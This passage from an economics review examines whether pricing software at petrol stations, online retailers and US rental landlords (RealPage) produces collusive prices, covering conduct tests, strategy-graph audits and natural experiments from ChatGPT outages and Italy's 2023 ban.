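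Two further checks help only partly. When the team replaced a station's own brand with another brand in the instrument, the effect disappeared. That makes a coincidental national trend less likely, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the brand's own strategy, because another brand's strategy would not have affected the station anyway. The second check used local broadband as the instrument, on the reasoning that cloud software needs a good connection and that broadband does not depend on a fuel brand's pricing policy. Margins again rose with adoption, by about five times the main estimate in the September 2020 draft and somewhat more than it in the next draft. The broadband data were too coarse to distinguish two stations in the same postcode, so the contrast between one adopter and two rests on the brand instrument alone.

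Shared software is harder to rule out as an explanation. If copies of one program test higher prices at the same moments, high prices appear to sell better than they would if only one seller raised them. Hansen and colleagues found in simulations that such correlated experiments led to high prices. Both this effect and coordination through a common vendor, which lawsuits over rental software allege, require at least two adopters, so the lack of an effect with one adopter rules out neither. Clark and Ershov call for a census of pricing software, partly to find out whether neighbouring stations use the same product.

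Neither the size of the rise nor its delay is specific to pricing software. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes research by David Byrne in Melbourne, where large fuel retailers used a private data-sharing platform to coordinate prices and raised margins by about 30%. Assad and colleagues note that human cartels in vitamins and bread also took a long time to reach high prices. A year's delay could mean that the programs were learning, or that managers were learning how their neighbour's software behaved.

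Laboratory work gives some independent support for the contrast. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) had people and programs sell an identical product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheapest seller and would pay at most 4. The programs used Q-learning, which tries actions and keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each. In two-seller markets, a person and a program charged about as much as two people did, while two programs charged more. Werner decided which markets got a program, so the choices of ambitious managers or brand headquarters cannot explain the difference.

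The pattern changed with three sellers. A market with one program and two people was more competitive than a market with three people, and prices could rise again as more sellers used programs. Werner's programs may also differ from those used at petrol stations. The experiment shows that programs that learned separately to pursue their own profit can produce the one-versus-two pattern, but it doesn't show that this happened in Germany.

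### Online sellers who cut prices, then reset them

Among online merchants, by contrast, adoption lowered prices. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* used an event study, which tracks prices before and after each adoption. Firms cut their prices by 16.93% when they started to use repricing tools, and market prices fell by 9.67%. Adoption of pricing software alone is therefore not a sign of coordination. A tool that always undercuts the cheapest rival can start a price war, especially if the rival has the same tool.

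Companies that sell repricing tools responded by developing "resetting" rules, which regularly raise a merchant's price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose seller A's rule undercuts seller B by a penny until the price falls to £10, then raises A's price to £15. If B's rule is to charge a penny less than A, B moves to £14.99, and the undercutting starts again. Musolff found that when a merchant adopted a resetting rule in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%.

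A's and B's rules share no target, although the result looks like cooperation. If customers stopped buying the product above £12, A's rule would still raise its price to £15, and B's would still follow to £14.99. Neither program adapts, so the pair is not steering. As with the thermostat, the goal belongs to the people behind the rule, either A's owner, who has learned how to move B's price, or the company that designed the rule. They would lower the reset price once sales fell.

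The competition-policy site The Sling reports that companies selling repricing tools advertise that their software avoids price wars and continuously tries to raise prices once a client has won Amazon's "Buy Box", the default offer on a product page. It also found no obvious sharing of sensitive information between competitors through these tools.

Musolff's model supports this reading. Merchants in the model choose their pricing rules with only their own profit in mind, yet the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price, which is what a single seller would charge. In an online appendix, Musolff examines an undercutting rule that faces a cycling one. The undercutting rule's owner can set the rule's lowest permitted price anywhere within a range without changing the prices customers see, so even a perfect price record would not reveal that setting.

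Cycles were still relatively rare in Musolff's data, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool. The model implies that cycles could become more common and prices could rise significantly if the available tools stayed the same.

### When one seller is faster

Software can also raise prices because one seller reacts faster than another. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied hourly prices for over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers. They found that each retailer changed prices at regular intervals, and that the intervals differed between firms. In the model they built on these facts, simple rules that respond to a rival's price can raise prices even though the firms compete.

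A small example shows why. Suppose two sellers have no costs and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is the other seller's. If they choose prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. Their total profit would be highest if both charged 6, earning 36 each. Now suppose one seller sets its price weekly, while the other's software responds immediately with its most profitable price. The slow seller knows the software will follow a price rise part of the way, so it charges about 4.29, and the software charges about 4.07. Both sellers charge more and earn more than when they chose at the same time, although each is maximizing only its own profit.

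A faster seller can do much more if it commits to a rule in advance. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) describes a firm that uses such a rule to push prices up by itself, even against a rival that considers only today's profit. In the example, the fast seller could program its software to charge 6.3 if the slow seller charges 8, and to set a price of 0 otherwise. The slow seller earns 18.4 by charging 8 and at most 18 by charging anything else, so it charges 8. The fast seller then earns 46.6, well above half of the 72 that the two could earn together, although their combined profit is only 65.

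Both prices are above the level that would maximize the pair's combined profit because one seller is influencing the other's price, and the other is responding as profitably as it can. An outsider who saw these prices might suspect an unusually effective cartel. Brown and MacKay's simulations also reached this outcome quickly when the slower rival used a learning program. A learning program can therefore end up at a high price without sharing a goal with the program that led it there.

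Assad and colleagues considered whether unequal speed could explain the German margins. If it did, a station without software should have earned more after its rival adopted it, but such stations did not earn more. This is good evidence against pressure from a single fast station in those markets, but weaker evidence against both stations following simple rules that respond to each other. In a 2019 version of their model, Brown and MacKay show that firms that compete by choosing such rules can reach higher prices than firms that choose prices simultaneously, even when the rules are linear.

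### Learning programs and fixed rules

These studies cover both programs that learn and programs that follow fixed rules, and for the German stations the answer is unknown.

| Software | Does it learn? | Observed or modelled effect |
|---|---|---|
| German petrol software | Vendors claim that it does, but the method is secret | Margins rose where every station in a small market adopted |
| Repricing tools in Musolff's study | Mostly fixed rules that merchants choose | Market prices fell |
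| Resetting rules | No | Prices rose where there were few serious competitors |
| Rules in Brown and MacKay's 2023 model | No | Prices can rise without collusion |
| Werner's programs | Yes in training, but fixed when playing against people | Prices were higher when both of two sellers used one |

Advertising makes it harder to tell self-learning pricing tools from simpler ones. Werner cites a survey of repricing tools for online sellers in which vendors described 27% as learning by themselves and 44% as using simpler methods such as fixed rules.

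The little that a2i has published describes a program that repeatedly gathers data on prices, sales, traffic and other conditions, uses a neural network to predict the results of different prices, and sets the price that best serves the station's objective. Assad and colleagues point out that the description does not mention deliberate experiments with prices. According to a theoretical result they cite, programs that only learn from rivals' past behaviour and then choose the best immediate response cannot reach a collusive outcome. Programs that try temporarily unprofitable prices can reach one. If German stations used the first kind, their higher margins would need another explanation, such as programs that plan a whole sequence of prices and react within minutes.

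People also influence how the software sets prices. Station owners can change its objective or set a minimum price, though one vendor estimated that 80–90% of owners keep the default settings. Daily intervention by owners is therefore an unlikely source of the German result, but people at the vendor chose those defaults.

Of the adoption studies, the German one comes closest to evidence of joint steering, because margins rose only where competing stations both used pricing programs. It does not test whether the two programs would move to a different price when that served the two stations better. An investigator could test this with the same kind of data by following pairs of adopters through a later local change, such as the opening of a bypass. To rule out a common vendor or a brand's instructions as the explanation, the investigator would also need to know which program each station ran,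 when it was switched on, and what headquarters had told the station to do.

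## Testing whether prices fit a joint objective

The German study left open whether two pricing programs would move to a different price when that served the pair better. A conduct test approaches this question with ordinary market records. It tests whether own profit or joint profit better explains what sellers charged, using places and years in which the two objectives would lead to different prices.

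The investigator first estimates demand, meaning how each seller's sales respond to every seller's price. Demand and a candidate objective together determine the markup, the gap between the price and the marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit). Subtracting that markup from the observed price gives the marginal cost the seller must have had if it was pursuing that objective. The investigator then looks for an instrument, a variable that affects markups but should not affect costs, and rejects the objective if its implied costs move with the instrument.

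### Why a single price cannot decide

Suppose two sellers face the demand

q1 = 100 − 2p1 + p2

q2 = 100 − 2p2 + p1

and each unit costs 20. Seller 1's own profit is (p1 − 20)(100 − 2p1 + p2), which peaks where 140 − 4p1 + p2 = 0. Seller 2 is in the same position, so both charge 140/3, or 46.67. If they maximise their total profit instead, each sells 100 − p at a common price p, and (p − 20)(100 − p) peaks at 60.

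If both sellers charge 60, they could be maximising joint profit, but sellers who care only about their own profit also charge 60 when each unit costs 40, because (100 + 2 × 40)/3 = 60. Outsiders seldom know the cost, so they usually cannot tell from the price alone which objective the sellers have.

For any number of products, the markups that an objective implies are

p − c = −(H ⊙ Ω)⁻¹ q

Here p, c and q are the vectors of prices, marginal costs and quantities. Ω is a matrix of demand responses, whose entry for products j and k is the change in k's sales when j's price rises by one unit. H is a matrix of the same size, whose entry for j and k is 1 if the seller of j takes the profit on k into account and 0 if not. The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplication of matching entries.

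In the example, the rows of Ω are (−2, 1) and (1, −2), and each seller sells 40 units at a price of 60. If each seller maximizes its own profit, H keeps only the two entries of −2, so the markup is 40/2 = 20 and the implied cost is 40. If the sellers maximize joint profit, H keeps every entry and each row adds up to −1, so the markup is 40/1 = 40 and the implied cost is 20.

Suppose the same firms also sell in a second town, where customers see the two products as less alike. Demand there is q1 = 100 − 2p1 + 0.5p2 and q2 = 100 − 2p2 + 0.5p1, and both firms charge 43.33.

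| Town | Price | Cost implied by own profit | Cost implied by joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Second | 43.33 | 25.83 | 20 |

The instrument is how similar the products seem to customers, which should not affect what they cost to supply. The prices fit firms maximizing their own profits only if costs happen to be much lower in the second town, whereas they fit firms maximizing joint profit with the same cost in both towns. If the firms had charged 51.43 in the second town, the result would have been reversed, and own-profit maximization would have implied a cost of 40 in both towns.

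The comparison can also help show whether the sellers adapt their prices to each town. Two sellers who charged 60 in both towns out of habit would fit neither objective, because the implied cost would jump from 40 to 55 under own profit and from 20 to 53 under joint profit. But a test that only ranks the two objectives would still rank own profit first, because its implied cost changes less. The result also depends on estimating demand correctly and on the instrument having no effect on costs.

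### Rental software in the United States

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) applied a conduct test to American apartment rents to study software that recommends a rent for each apartment. RealPage's YieldStar and a rival company's Lease Rent Options (LRO) dominated the market for this software until 2017. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and settled the case in November 2025.

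The data cover annual rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, and by the last year they included 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. Calder-Wang and Kim identified adopters and the programs they used from conference surveys, vendors' announcements and web searches, whereas Assad and colleagues had to infer from pricing patterns which German petrol stations used software. By 2019, adopters managed about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments, and they included all 20 of the largest management companies.

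One weakness is that the data show only who managed each building in 2019. A building that an adopter took over in 2015 would wrongly count as using software before then. Calder-Wang and Kim argue that such mistakes understate the differences between adopters and non-adopters and make the conduct test less likely to favour joint profit.

### Rents in the recession and the recovery

Pricing software could raise rents without coordination by reacting faster to demand. Calder-Wang and Kim call this "responsive pricing" and use the recession of 2008–2010 to look for it. In a slump, a landlord with responsive software should cut rents sooner than others and fill more apartments. Landlords who maximise joint profit should charge at least as much as others and leave more apartments empty. In a boom, both explanations predict higher rents and lower occupancy for adopters, so data from a boom cannot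 distinguish between them.

They compared adopters with non-adopters in the same metropolitan area and quality range, using difference-in-differences. In 2009, adopters' rents were about 3.7% lower than they would have been without adoption. In 2015, during the recovery, their rents were about 2.7% higher and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. Adopters also cut rents more in areas where unemployment rose more.

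Calder-Wang and Kim call this strong evidence of responsive pricing. The evidence is good for rents but weaker for occupancy. Using their preferred method, they estimated the 2009 rise in occupancy at 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When they used an instrument for adoption, based on how common the software was in the other cities where a management company operated, they found a small and statistically insignificant fall.

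Lower rents in the slump do not rule out a joint objective, because the same program could both follow demand and give weight to other users' profits. Few buildings used the software in 2009, so a joint objective would have had little effect then. Learning programs that coordinate may also respond to booms and slumps differently than a simple model predicts. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) simulated pairs of Q-learning programs that could see whether demand was high or low before setting a price. When the programs gave great weight to future profits, they mostly charged the same high price in both conditions. When they gave moderate weight to future profits, they mostly cut prices in booms, when undercutting a rival is most profitable, and kept them fairly high in slumps. An investigator who treated high boom prices as the mark of collusion would miss the second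 pattern.

### Neighbourhoods where more landlords use the same program

The next test compared only adopters, setting those in neighbourhoods where the same program was more common against those where it was less common. If software only makes prices more responsive, rents and occupancy at adopters' buildings should rise or fall together as more neighbours adopt it. If users of a program maximise joint profit, rents should rise and occupancy should fall, because a tenant who rejects a high rent has fewer buildings outside the group to move to.

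Rents and occupancy moved in opposite directions. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of a census tract's apartments that used YieldStar was associated with 0.4% higher rents and 0.4 points lower occupancy at YieldStar buildings. For LRO, the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 points. These estimates compare each building with itself over time and allow for trends in its part of the market. A local boom in demand would also raise rents, but it should raise occupancy too.

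Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge that this comparison cannot rule out rising costs as an explanation. If apartments became more expensive to run in the neighbourhoods where a program was spreading, rents would rise and occupancy would fall without any coordination.

The prevalence of the other program had no significant effect at the census-tract level. In the larger postal-code areas, two effects on occupancy were significant, but they had opposite signs and neither came with a significant change in rents. Coordination between the two programs' users would not produce this pattern.

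### The conduct test

The formal test used data from ten cities, including Atlanta, Dallas, Los Angeles and Seattle, from 2009 to 2019. In the demand model, each household chooses among the apartments in its part of the city or rents somewhere outside the data, and its sensitivity to rent depends on its income. According to the estimates, landlords could gain from raising rents together because they would lose fewer tenants. A building that raises its rent by 1% alone loses about 3.3% of its tenants on average, but if every building in the data did the same, they would typically lose only about 1.3%.

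In this version of H, the entry for two buildings is 1 if they have the same owner, τ if they have different owners but use the same program, and 0 otherwise. When τ is 0, the objective is each owner's own profit, and when τ is 1, it is the joint profit of all users of a program. Because the software recommends nothing to non-adopters, the calculation treats adopters separately and does not depend on how non-adopters set their rents.

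The instrument is based on how closely a building's rivals resemble it in age, number of bedrooms and quality class. A building with many close substitutes should have a lower markup, but its rivals' characteristics should not affect its running costs. Calder-Wang and Kim allowed those costs to differ between buildings and to rise steeply as a building filled up. For each objective, they then measured how strongly the remaining variation in implied costs was related to the instrument.

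The test statistic compares the two objectives. A positive value favours the wider one, which is joint profit rather than own profit in the top three rows of the table. A value above 1.96 is statistically significant.

| Comparison | Years | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Own or joint profit, LRO users | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| Own or joint profit, YieldStar users | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| Own or joint profit, all RealPage customers after the merger | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
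| Joint profit within each program, or across both | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

For the top two rows, the paper's discussion gives 2.67 and 2.93 instead of the figures in its table of results. All four values are significant, so the conclusion is the same. However, 2.21 is not far above the threshold, and Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the uncertainty from only 50 random redraws of the management companies. The result also held in a stricter version of the test in which each management company already maximised profit across all its buildings, so coordination inside large management companies is an unlikely explanation.

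The test detected that users of the same program priced as if they counted each other's profits, but it is less informative about how much they counted them. Small values of τ also fitted significantly better than zero, so the landlords might act as if they gave one another's profits partial weight. The test could not settle whether users of different programs competed. When the investigators gave the other program's users a weight of only 0.1, the statistic was 1.92, just short of significance.

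The model treats each year's rents as a single decision rather than a sequence of moves and replies. Calder-Wang and Kim consider this reasonable for apartments on long leases but warn against using the test in markets where such dynamics matter. Two petrol stations that respond to each other's price changes within minutes would be such a market. The test needs quantities as well as prices, and a public record of pump prices does not include litres sold.

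### The 2017 merger

In December 2017, RealPage bought LRO. The purchase looks like a useful natural experiment because it put two large groups of landlords under one vendor. If the landlords then began to maximise joint profit, the purchase should have raised rents most where YieldStar and LRO had split the local market evenly, and little where one program already dominated.

Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. This is weak evidence either way about whether the software had coordinated its users, because the merger changed who owned the software without clearly changing the software. The purchase did not immediately combine the programs. RealPage stated in 2024 that neither program had access to the other's database, and the Justice Department also described them as running separately in its complaint. About 1.5 million apartments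 used LRO at the time of the purchase, and about the same number did in 2023. The insignificant test result for 2018–2019 is weak evidence for the same reason, although smaller values of τ still gave significant results in those years.

### Twenty-five dollars a month

For 2019, the model's markups were on average $24.90 per apartment per month higher under joint profit than under own profit. Calder-Wang and Kim apply this figure to the roughly 4.2 million apartments nationwide that use the two programs and arrive at about $1.5 billion a year. But $24.90 × 4.2 million is about $105 million a month, which they also report, and that comes to $1.26 billion a year.

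Calder-Wang and Kim's slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026 give $53 a month as the headline figure. In the paper, $53 is a hypothetical figure for 2019 that assumes all RealPage customers coordinated fully after the merger. The test did not significantly favour that assumption, so $25 has better support. Both figures are differences between two models' predictions, not measured rises in rent. They also leave out any rent increases by non-adopters in response, so Calder-Wang and Kim think the true effect is probably larger.

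One could argue from RealPage's own figures that the effect must be small. The company says that YieldStar and its successor cover 6.7% of rentals in US metropolitan areas, that LRO covers 3.7%, and that landlords may modify or ignore the recommended rents. The $25 gap is also only about 1.4% of the average rent in the ten cities.

Calder-Wang and Kim reply that national shares understate the software's local importance. The software covers more than 30% of rentals in buildings with at least 20 apartments. In Irvine, California, 72 of the 78 buildings in the data had adopted pricing software by 2019. Managers reportedly accept 80–90% of the recommendations. Since American apartment buildings house over 40 million people, a small increase in rents can move a lot of money from tenants to landlords.

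A small effect would not be evidence against a joint objective, because the size of the markup depends on the group's market power as well as on what it is trying to maximise. Landlords who control a small share of the market cannot raise rents far even if they coordinate perfectly, because tenants can leave for other buildings. In the demand model, about 79% of households who leave a building in the data choose housing that the data does not cover.

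Software can also lower rents overall. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that adopters in Seattle charged less in 2009 than they would have without the software, because faster reactions to weak demand outweighed the small effect of coordination. By 2019, both effects raised rents.

### What could make landlords price as a group

Calder-Wang and Kim write, "We do not detect the 'act' of coordination". By "coordination" they mean only that markups fit joint-profit maximisation. They had no access to the programs and do not claim to know how such markups arose. Their result is evidence that prices were set as if to serve a joint objective, and several explanations for this remain.

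The vendor might have designed the program to pursue joint profit. Harrington has argued that vendors have a reason not to do this, because recommending uncompetitive prices could put off new customers. Calder-Wang and Kim answer that a program whose benefits grew with its number of users could help a vendor keep existing customers. Human operators could also have coordinated. The Justice Department's complaint mentions separate user-group meetings for LRO and for RealPage's other programs, so landlords who used the same software could have reached an understanding with each other.

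Alternatively, the program could have misjudged demand. RealPage has said that its software uses combined, anonymised rent data from many sources to estimate how sensitive tenants are to price. Outsiders do not know whether this estimate describes one landlord acting alone or all users acting together. In the two-seller example, a seller who raises its price by 1 alone loses two customers, but if both sellers raise their prices by 1, each loses one. A program that assumed a loss of one customer would recommend 60 to each seller even if it calculated each seller's profit separately.

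### Sellers who ignore their rivals

Programs can make this mistake on their own. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied "oblivious" sellers, who learn demand from only their own prices and sales, and "informed" sellers, who also use their rivals' prices. Both kinds repeatedly estimate demand, choose the price that looks best and add a small random change so that they can keep learning.

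In the two-seller example, an oblivious seller estimates that raising its price by 1 changes its sales by

−2 + r

where r is how much the rival's price has tended to rise when its own rose by 1. If the two prices have moved independently, r is 0, and the seller learns the correct response. Both sellers then end up at 46.67. If the prices have been equal and moved in step, r is 1, the estimate is −1, and the price that looks best is 60.

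The same thing happens in the second town if the prices move in step. Each seller estimates a response of −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 and charges 43.33, the joint-profit price. In a conduct test, these sellers would match the joint-profit prices row by row, although neither uses information about the other. The test can show that prices follow the level that maximizes the group's profit as conditions change, but it cannot show whether the cause is punishment, instructions or a shared error.

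Wu and Zeevi found that such prices are fragile. In simulations with random variation in demand, two oblivious sellers with identical settings ended up anywhere from near the competitive price to near the collusive price. Most runs settled above the competitive price when both sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, but prices clustered around the competitive level when one kept experimenting much more than the other. If all oblivious sellers experimented permanently, their prices converged to the competitive level.

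In markets with both informed sellers and oblivious ones, which ignored their rivals, the informed sellers earned more. If each seller chose its method in its own interest, all would become informed and prices would be competitive. Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring rivals does not reliably produce collusive prices.

They also consider matching rates of experimentation unlikely unless sellers explicitly coordinate. That argument is weaker for sellers who use the same vendor's product, since copies with the same default settings would experiment at the same rate. The analysis also assumes that demand is linear, so it does not show how common these outcomes are in real markets.

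### Auditing the programs themselves

With access to the algorithms' own data, an auditor could answer questions that can't be answered from prices alone. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes one such approach, in which Hartline and co-authors define when an algorithm is plausibly not colluding and test this statistically on the data the algorithm has collected.

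Such an audit can use regret, the difference between what a seller earned and what it could have earned with the best reply to its rivals' actual prices. When both sellers in the example charge 60 and each unit costs 20, each earns 40 × 40 = 1,600. If one of them charged 50 instead, its best reply, it would sell 60 units and earn 1,800, so its regret at 60 is 200. Regret is zero when both charge the competitive price of 46.67. It is also zero when both charge 60 if each unit costs 40.

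The auditor therefore needs to know the cost, which a profit-maximising program usually has as an input. The program's price experiments also show how its sales respond, so the auditor may not need a demand model for the whole market. Those experiments are useful only if they were independent of the rival's. If the two prices had always moved together, the program's own data would make 60 look like the best price, and a naive audit would find no regret.

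High regret does not prove collusion either. Wu and Zeevi show that an oblivious seller who experiments much less than a rival will generally keep earning less than it would with its best reply, even when prices are not collusive. A seller with high regret passed up profit, but the cause could be restraint or bad software.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose a different audit that doesn't require knowing costs or demand. The auditor obtains frozen copies of two firms' pricing programs and records the price each would set next for every possible pair of current prices. The results form a "strategy graph", in which an arrow leads from each pair of prices to the next. The auditor can follow the arrows from any starting pair until the prices settle.

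If two programs each choose a low, middle or high price, there are nine possible pairs of prices. Two programs that always compete go straight to the low price from all nine. If two programs sustain a high price with punishment and either one departs from it, both charge the low price for a period and then return to the high price. In the simplest case, seven of the nine pairs lead to the low pair, and the low pair leads back to the high pair.

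This produces two differences between the graphs. In the competitive graph, all nine pairs, including the resting point itself, lead directly to the resting point, while only two do in the punishing graph. The punishing graph also has a bottleneck, since every route back to the high price goes through the low pair. The auditor can measure both differences without knowing which prices are high or low.

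Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested these measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, with 15 possible prices for each program. They scored each pair's profits on an index from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the monopoly level. Bottleneck size had a correlation of 0.67 with this index, and the number of price pairs leading directly to the resting point had a correlation of −0.67. The measures worked best when programs gave great weight to future profits. When programs gave them little weight, hardly any sustained high prices, and neither measure was informative.

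In another test, programs that had learned in separate runs were matched with new partners, and the average profit index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. All of these programs used the same learning method and settings, so the high prices depended on the programs having learned together, not just on their shared design.

A strategy graph includes responses to price cuts that never happened, but it cannot establish collusion by itself. A bottleneck might come from an operational limit or from an arbitrary response to prices that a program rarely encountered in training, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no threshold that would work in every market. Their measures also miss agreements in which programs punish a price cut by competing forever, because the graph then has no route back to the high price.

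The method also faces practical obstacles. Testing two programs that choose from 15 prices and remember one period requires 225 queries, but testing three programs that remember two periods requires more than 11 million. Commercial programs may keep learning, set prices partly at random or use information that the auditor does not have. The auditor must also verify that the frozen copies match the programs in use. Eschenbaum and Meylahn have so far tested the method only on simulated markets with two sellers.

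Those simulations also kept demand fixed. A graph can show that two programs return to a high price after a cut, but not that they would choose a different price if demand changed. To test whether the programs jointly steer prices toward maximum joint profit, an auditor would have to change the demand information they receive, repeat the queries and see whether they settle on the price that maximizes joint profit under the new demand.

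## Outages, switch-offs and bans

An auditor with copies of two pricing programs could test whether they jointly pursue a goal by changing the information they receive. Outsiders have to wait for an interruption, such as a service failing, an owner switching a program off or a city banning it. When programs successfully control an outcome, their effect is hard to see in ordinary records, but it can become visible when part of that control stops.

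### The compensation test

Suppose that many systems together cancel a disturbance d with variance 1, each supplying an equal share of the correction. The outcome y then shows only unrelated variation u, with variance 0.04. A fault takes half of the systems offline. If the others keep their usual shares, they cancel only half of the disturbance, so

y = d/2 + u

and the variance of y rises to 1/4 + 0.04 = 0.29. If the others double their corrections, it stays at 0.04. If they make up a fraction k of the missing correction, the variance is

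(1 − k)²/4 + 0.04

so a variance of about 0.10 would mean that they made up half of it.

Only a few readings are needed if they are independent. Ten independent readings, normally distributed around a known target, would have a variance below 0.073 in 95% of cases with full compensation, and above 0.114 in 95% of cases with no compensation. But readings taken seconds apart are rarely independent, so hundreds of them from one short outage may provide little more information than a handful.

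The disturbance d must also continue during the outage. If d barely varies then, the variance of y will stay low whatever the surviving systems do, so the investigator has to measure both d and y.

Even if the remaining systems compensated for those that failed, this would not prove that they share a goal. Suppose trading programs buy a share on the exchange where it is cheaper and sell it on another where it is more expensive, which narrows the price gap. When half the programs fail, the gap widens, so the others can earn more by trading, and their trades close it again. Each program may be acting only for its own profit. Raising the exchanges' fees above what these trades earn could help distinguish the two explanations, because programs trading for their own profit would stop, while a group whose goal was to close the gap would continue at a loss.

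Human operators can also compensate for an outage. Staff may notice the failure and adjust the surviving programs by hand, or firms may move their failed programs to a backup vendor, so fewer systems are missing than the investigator assumes. Timing can help rule out manual adjustment. If an outcome recovers within a second of a fault at four in the morning, staff are unlikely to have restored it, although an automatic backup could have.

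A rise to 0.29 does not rule out a joint goal either. The remaining agents may have had no spare capacity, or the outage may have ended before they could react. In a group that divides its work, such as the programming teams in which each agent handled one step of a calculation, the others may be unable to replace a missing member even if they all pursue the same goal.

### ChatGPT outages and stock trading

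Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, made early use of AI service failures as natural experiments by comparing stock trading during ChatGPT outages with normal trading. According to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, they studied eight major outages between February and August 2023, during which trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6%. The fall was larger for companies that had published news just before or during the outage, as a tool for digesting documents should matter most for those companies.

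Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, asked whether ChatGPT makes small investors trade alike. The study covers 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours and lasted 16 to 390 minutes. For each of 2,340 stocks, it compares five-minute intervals during an outage with the same times of day on the five preceding trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, and their number of trades fell by 6.3%. A repeat of the analysis with each outage dated one day earlier found no statistically significant fall in either measure.

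Stocks also moved together less during outages. The strongest common pattern in their returns accounted for 11.4% of the variation across the market, compared with 17.0% at comparison times. That is a large drop, given that small investors' trades fell by only 6%. How much stocks move together also varies from day to day for many other reasons, so 21 outages can give only a rough estimate of ChatGPT's contribution.

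If the estimate is roughly right, it measures the influence of a shared model. People who ask the same program similar questions get similar answers, and can then make similar trades at the same time without knowing about each other. The study also distinguishes this from ordinary herding, in which investors copy each other. An investigator who saw only the trades might mistake the users of one chatbot for a coordinated group.

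Other work also suggests that AI tools influence trading. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which small investors' trades began to follow AI-generated readings of company news soon after ChatGPT's release, and stopped following them during outages. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices took longer to absorb information during outages. Its model implies that AI tools make markets more efficient at first, but less efficient once too many investors make the same mistakes.

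The studies reach different conclusions about whether ChatGPT's influence is good for markets, even where their measurements match. Cheng and colleagues found that individual trades moved prices less during outages, as did Xiaoxue He. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fewer well-informed investors were trading. Xiaoxue He concludes that small investors had gone back to buying after price falls and selling after rises, which makes it easier for others to trade. An outage can show that access to ChatGPT changed trading, but not why.

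All of these studies assume that outages occur for reasons unrelated to the market. Xiaoxue He could identify the cause of 11 of the 21 outages, and none had a plausible connection to stock prices. However, in *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of 5,868 service failures at 30 AI and infrastructure providers from 2025 and 2026, 95% of the vendors' status reports gave no root cause. Of the disruptions affecting developers that model vendors did explain, 19% were due to overload and 27% to cloud services the vendors relied on. Dramatic news could change trading and also bring in enough users to overload a chatbot. A cloud fault could disable a broker's website at the same time as the chatbot.

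### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT for violating privacy law. The ban did not depend on how Italian programmers or companies were performing, and other European countries did not ban it, so researchers could use difference-in-differences.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and elsewhere. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Italians also used more tools to bypass internet blocks, so many of them may have lost ChatGPT only briefly.

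The same economists enlarged the sample to more than 36,000 users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and found that less experienced users' output rose during the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban but found that novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users' productivity did not change significantly. The 2024 paper counts users as less experienced if their accounts were created in or after 2017, whereas *Beyond Code* groups users by how many months they had been on GitHub. Even with a sudden ban and an obvious comparison group, the two studies did not settle whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt beginners.

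Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI lost about 9% of their stock-market value during the ban relative to those with less. Comparing companies within Italy removes shocks that hit all of them equally, but not those that hit technology-heavy companies harder. The figure also reflects what investors expected AI to be worth to these companies in future, not just a few weeks of lost work.

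According to Xiaoxue He, Even-Tov and colleagues found that the ban made the stocks in investors' portfolios more correlated. This can be true even though stocks moved together less during outages, because an investor without ChatGPT might choose a less varied set of stocks even if the market as a whole became less synchronised.

### Trading bots that kept running

Stock records do not show who used ChatGPT, and they mix human decisions with automated ones. Wu avoided part of this problem by studying 8,997 addresses on Ethereum that traded automatically or released automated trading programs. Ethereum is a public blockchain that records both the release of these programs and their trades.

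On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of addresses releasing a new trading program fell to 0.67 of its usual level (plausible range 0.49 to 0.92). Two days later it was 0.66. The estimate for the third day was 1.23, which would fit delayed work catching up but was not statistically distinguishable from normal. The number of the same operators' addresses releasing contracts of any kind, most of which had nothing to do with trading, hardly changed, so a general slowdown on the blockchain is an unlikely explanation.

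Programs already running kept trading during outages at any of 17 model vendors. The rate of arbitrage (profiting from price differences between exchanges on the blockchain) was 0.99 times normal, with a range from 0.96 to 1.02. On a second network, Base, it was 1.00. The evidence about new programs on Base was more mixed. Operators signed fewer new contracts of all kinds during OpenAI outages, but the number of new trading programs did not change when Wu counted outages at all vendors.

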